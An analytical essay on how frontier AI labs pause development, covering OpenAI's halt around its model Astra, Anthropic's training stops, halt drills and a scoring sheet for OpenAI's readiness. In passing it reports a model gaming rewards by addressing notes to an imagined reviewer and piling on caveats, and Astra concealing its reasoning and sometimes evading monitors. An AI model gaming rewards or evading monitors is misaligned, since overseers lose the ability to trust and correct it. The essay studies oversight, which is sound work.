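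OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required the company to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI therefore had to finish its standard for restarting development while it was waiting to restart.

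It is debatable whether OpenAI followed the rule. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout. OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt applied only once it confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. It announced that same day that its safeguards were good enough for release, so on this reading the duty never required it to stop anything. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. On that basis, the duty began in early August, and OpenAI met it only in part, unless the security controls it listed on 7 August already counted as the missing standard.

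OpenAI's framework does not require a pause after an incident like the one in July, so the company had to decide at the time how long to stop reinforcement learning, which runs to include, and what would justify restarting the largest run. Under the framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI has not said in its announcements who made the decisions about this pause.

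OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* includes a worked example of nearly the same case. In it, staff forecast that a model will reach the Critical level for cybersecurity within six months. Training stops until safeguards are in place, and an outside audit confirms them before the model can reach that level. With Astra, OpenAI had days of warning instead of months, and the model was already at the dangerous level.

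The evidence for going ahead was mixed. In tests that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of doing their assigned task, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to. The 30-minute rule depends on those monitors. OpenAI acknowledged the trend and is investigating it, but the company itself judged the overall risk acceptable.

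OpenAI said that the new security measures had caused great cost and delay, but gave no figure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the incident, which is trivial for a company of this size. The monitoring will cost more over time, since it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

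### Anthropic's stops

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several stops, most of them unknown to outsiders until its publication on 31 August. The earliest came in February, when Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. For example, the model addressed notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned, and piled on caveats to score well for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the tasks. It lost little because it had noticed the problem quickly and had a clean checkpoint to return to.

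In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It had been producing these environments, each a set of tasks with a way of scoring the model's answers, faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could win by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze did not require all training to stop, so it is better evidence that Anthropic can impose quality control than that it can halt development.

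Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. A lab could set similar criteria for ending a longer stop, because staff who know when work can resume are less likely to treat the stop as the end of their jobs.

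After the July disclosure, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments remained on hold pending manual review or better monitoring. The company planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

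Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, so it had probably begun by the middle of the month. Yet on 14 August, according to Axios, Anthropic was arguing that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. That argument may be compatible with the pause, which covered only some environments. But nobody outside the company could have known about the pause, so it could not reassure governments or encourage other labs to do the same.

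Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. A manager deciding whether to halt a company's main project would face much more pressure than these reviewers did. That strengthens the case for having outsiders judge whether an alarm is false.

The two labs' stops show that a frontier developer can halt parts of its work for days or weeks and start again without obvious harm to its business. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. But Mills and Sabin write of the two companies that "neither is stopping," and both kept selling their products and training other models.

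The labs also had strong reasons of their own to pause. Models that break out of a test can damage a lab's own systems and expose it to lawsuits. Axios quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, as saying that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A lab that repairs its own security under these conditions has not shown that it would accept large losses to protect strangers. None of the stops lasted long enough to use up a lab's cash, force it to break a computing contract or make it decide what to do with its model weights.

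### Testing a lab before it has to stop

A lab can test most of the steps in shutting itself down, though it can't rehearse the closure itself. The cheapest method is a table-top exercise, in which the people who would run a stop talk through an invented emergency.

A rehearsal might begin with a test result that arrives at five o'clock on a Friday and suggests that a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive is on a flight, and the head of research says the test is faulty. An hour later, a cloud supplier asks whether it can rent the idle chips to someone else, and a journalist calls. The organisers record how long someone with authority takes to order the halt, and which questions nobody in the room could answer.

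Discussing a halt is easier than carrying one out, so the lab should also practise on real work. In a timed partial halt, an examiner picks an hour without warning, and the lab must stop a fifth of its research computing. The examiner measures how long the last job took to stop, how many jobs were missing from the lab's list, how much work the lab lost and how long it took to restart. One senior manager should be assigned to argue against the halt, because somebody would in a real one.

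A lab could afford to rehearse a short, partial stop. Anthropic's computing for research and development cost about $54 million a day in the first half of 2026, so stopping a fifth of it for four hours would waste about $1.8 million. Stopping all of it for a month would waste about $1.6 billion, which a lab is unlikely to spend on a rehearsal. It would have to test the later months of a stop on paper, by checking whether its reserve, contracts and staffing would last.

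Labs used to promise exercises of this kind. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI called for safety drills at least once a year to build "muscle memory" and to test how the company would respond under commercial and cultural pressure. The 2025 version gave drills lower priority, in favour of continually attacking the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Those attacks are useful, but they don't test whether managers would stop. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised procedures for pausing training and exercises to test them. The governance commitments in its July 2026 policy include neither the procedures nor the exercises. They include a yearly outside review of whether the company has followed its own procedures, and Anthropic could ask those reviewers to observe a halt too.

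A lab that sets its own drill can make it easy, so an outside examiner should choose the scenario and the time. The examiner should also see the computer logs directly and publish the results, including any failures and the lab's deadline for fixing them. The lab can keep secret the locations of its weights and the details of its security, because they would help a thief.

Some tests need several organisations. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry where labs, cloud companies and government agencies would file their plans for particular emergencies. Drills would show where the plans clash, and a company could forfeit a bond if its declared trigger occurred and it did not act. For example, a lab might expect its cloud supplier to hold idle chips in reserve, while the supplier plans to rent them out the same day. It would be much better to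 discover this by comparing their plans than during a stop. But the bond would work only if the registry could establish that the trigger had occurred, which a reluctant lab would dispute.

### A scoring sheet

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept a claim about who can stop an AI system only if it includes a named owner, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation. A lab that has done neither should admit it.

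The sheet below is more lenient, to show partial progress. A lab gets 0 for a step if there is no public evidence of preparation, 1 for a written plan or promise, and 2 if it reports having used or tested the step and gives a date and a number. For 3, it must also name the person responsible, and an independent observer must have watched the use or test. The scores are for OpenAI, which has published the most detailed account of a stop linked to a written threshold.

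| Step | Public evidence about OpenAI, up to September 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can order the stop | The framework gives the decision to the chief executive or a delegate, but the announcements name nobody | 1 |
| Training halts | Two weeks for some training, and until 28 August for the largest run | 2 |
| Internal use is limited | Closer monitoring of Astra from 7 August, with a 30-minute limit for dismissing serious alerts | 2 |
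| The weights are safe, even after a closure | Encryption and shared approval for access, but no named holder after a closure | 1 |
| Governments and the public hear quickly | It published the Astra finding within a day, though it announced the training pause only on 18 August | 2 |
| Money and essential services last through a long stop | Nothing in the framework or the announcements | 0 |
| A restart test exists beforehand | A general duty to reduce the risk sufficiently, but no finished standard for the Critical level | 1 |
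| The lab holds drills | A promise in 2023 that it downgraded in 2025, and no published results | 0 |
| **Total** | | **9 out of 24** |

OpenAI scores best on the steps it has had to take and worst on those that only a long stop would require. This pattern matters more than the total, because a high score elsewhere would not make up for the 0 for money and services. A lab that runs out of cash in the third month will fail, however quickly it stopped.

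The sheet measures public evidence, so a secretive lab may be better prepared than its score suggests. OpenAI, for example, may have unpublished plans. Outsiders still have no reason to rely on such plans, but the lab could get credit by letting an examiner confirm that they exist. A lab could also inflate its score by staging trivial stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn against counting stops, because a high count may mean either that supervision is alert or that earlier controls are weak. They would rather count the decisions that changed after somebody objected.

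OpenAI could quickly raise its total score to 13 with two changes that would delay research by a few hours at most. Disclosing who ordered the August pause, the date, and the number of runs it covered would raise the first score from 1 to 2. A timed halt with a named owner and an independent observer would raise the last from 0 to 3. Raising the score for money and services would be much more expensive, because OpenAI would have to set aside cash it could otherwise spend on training.
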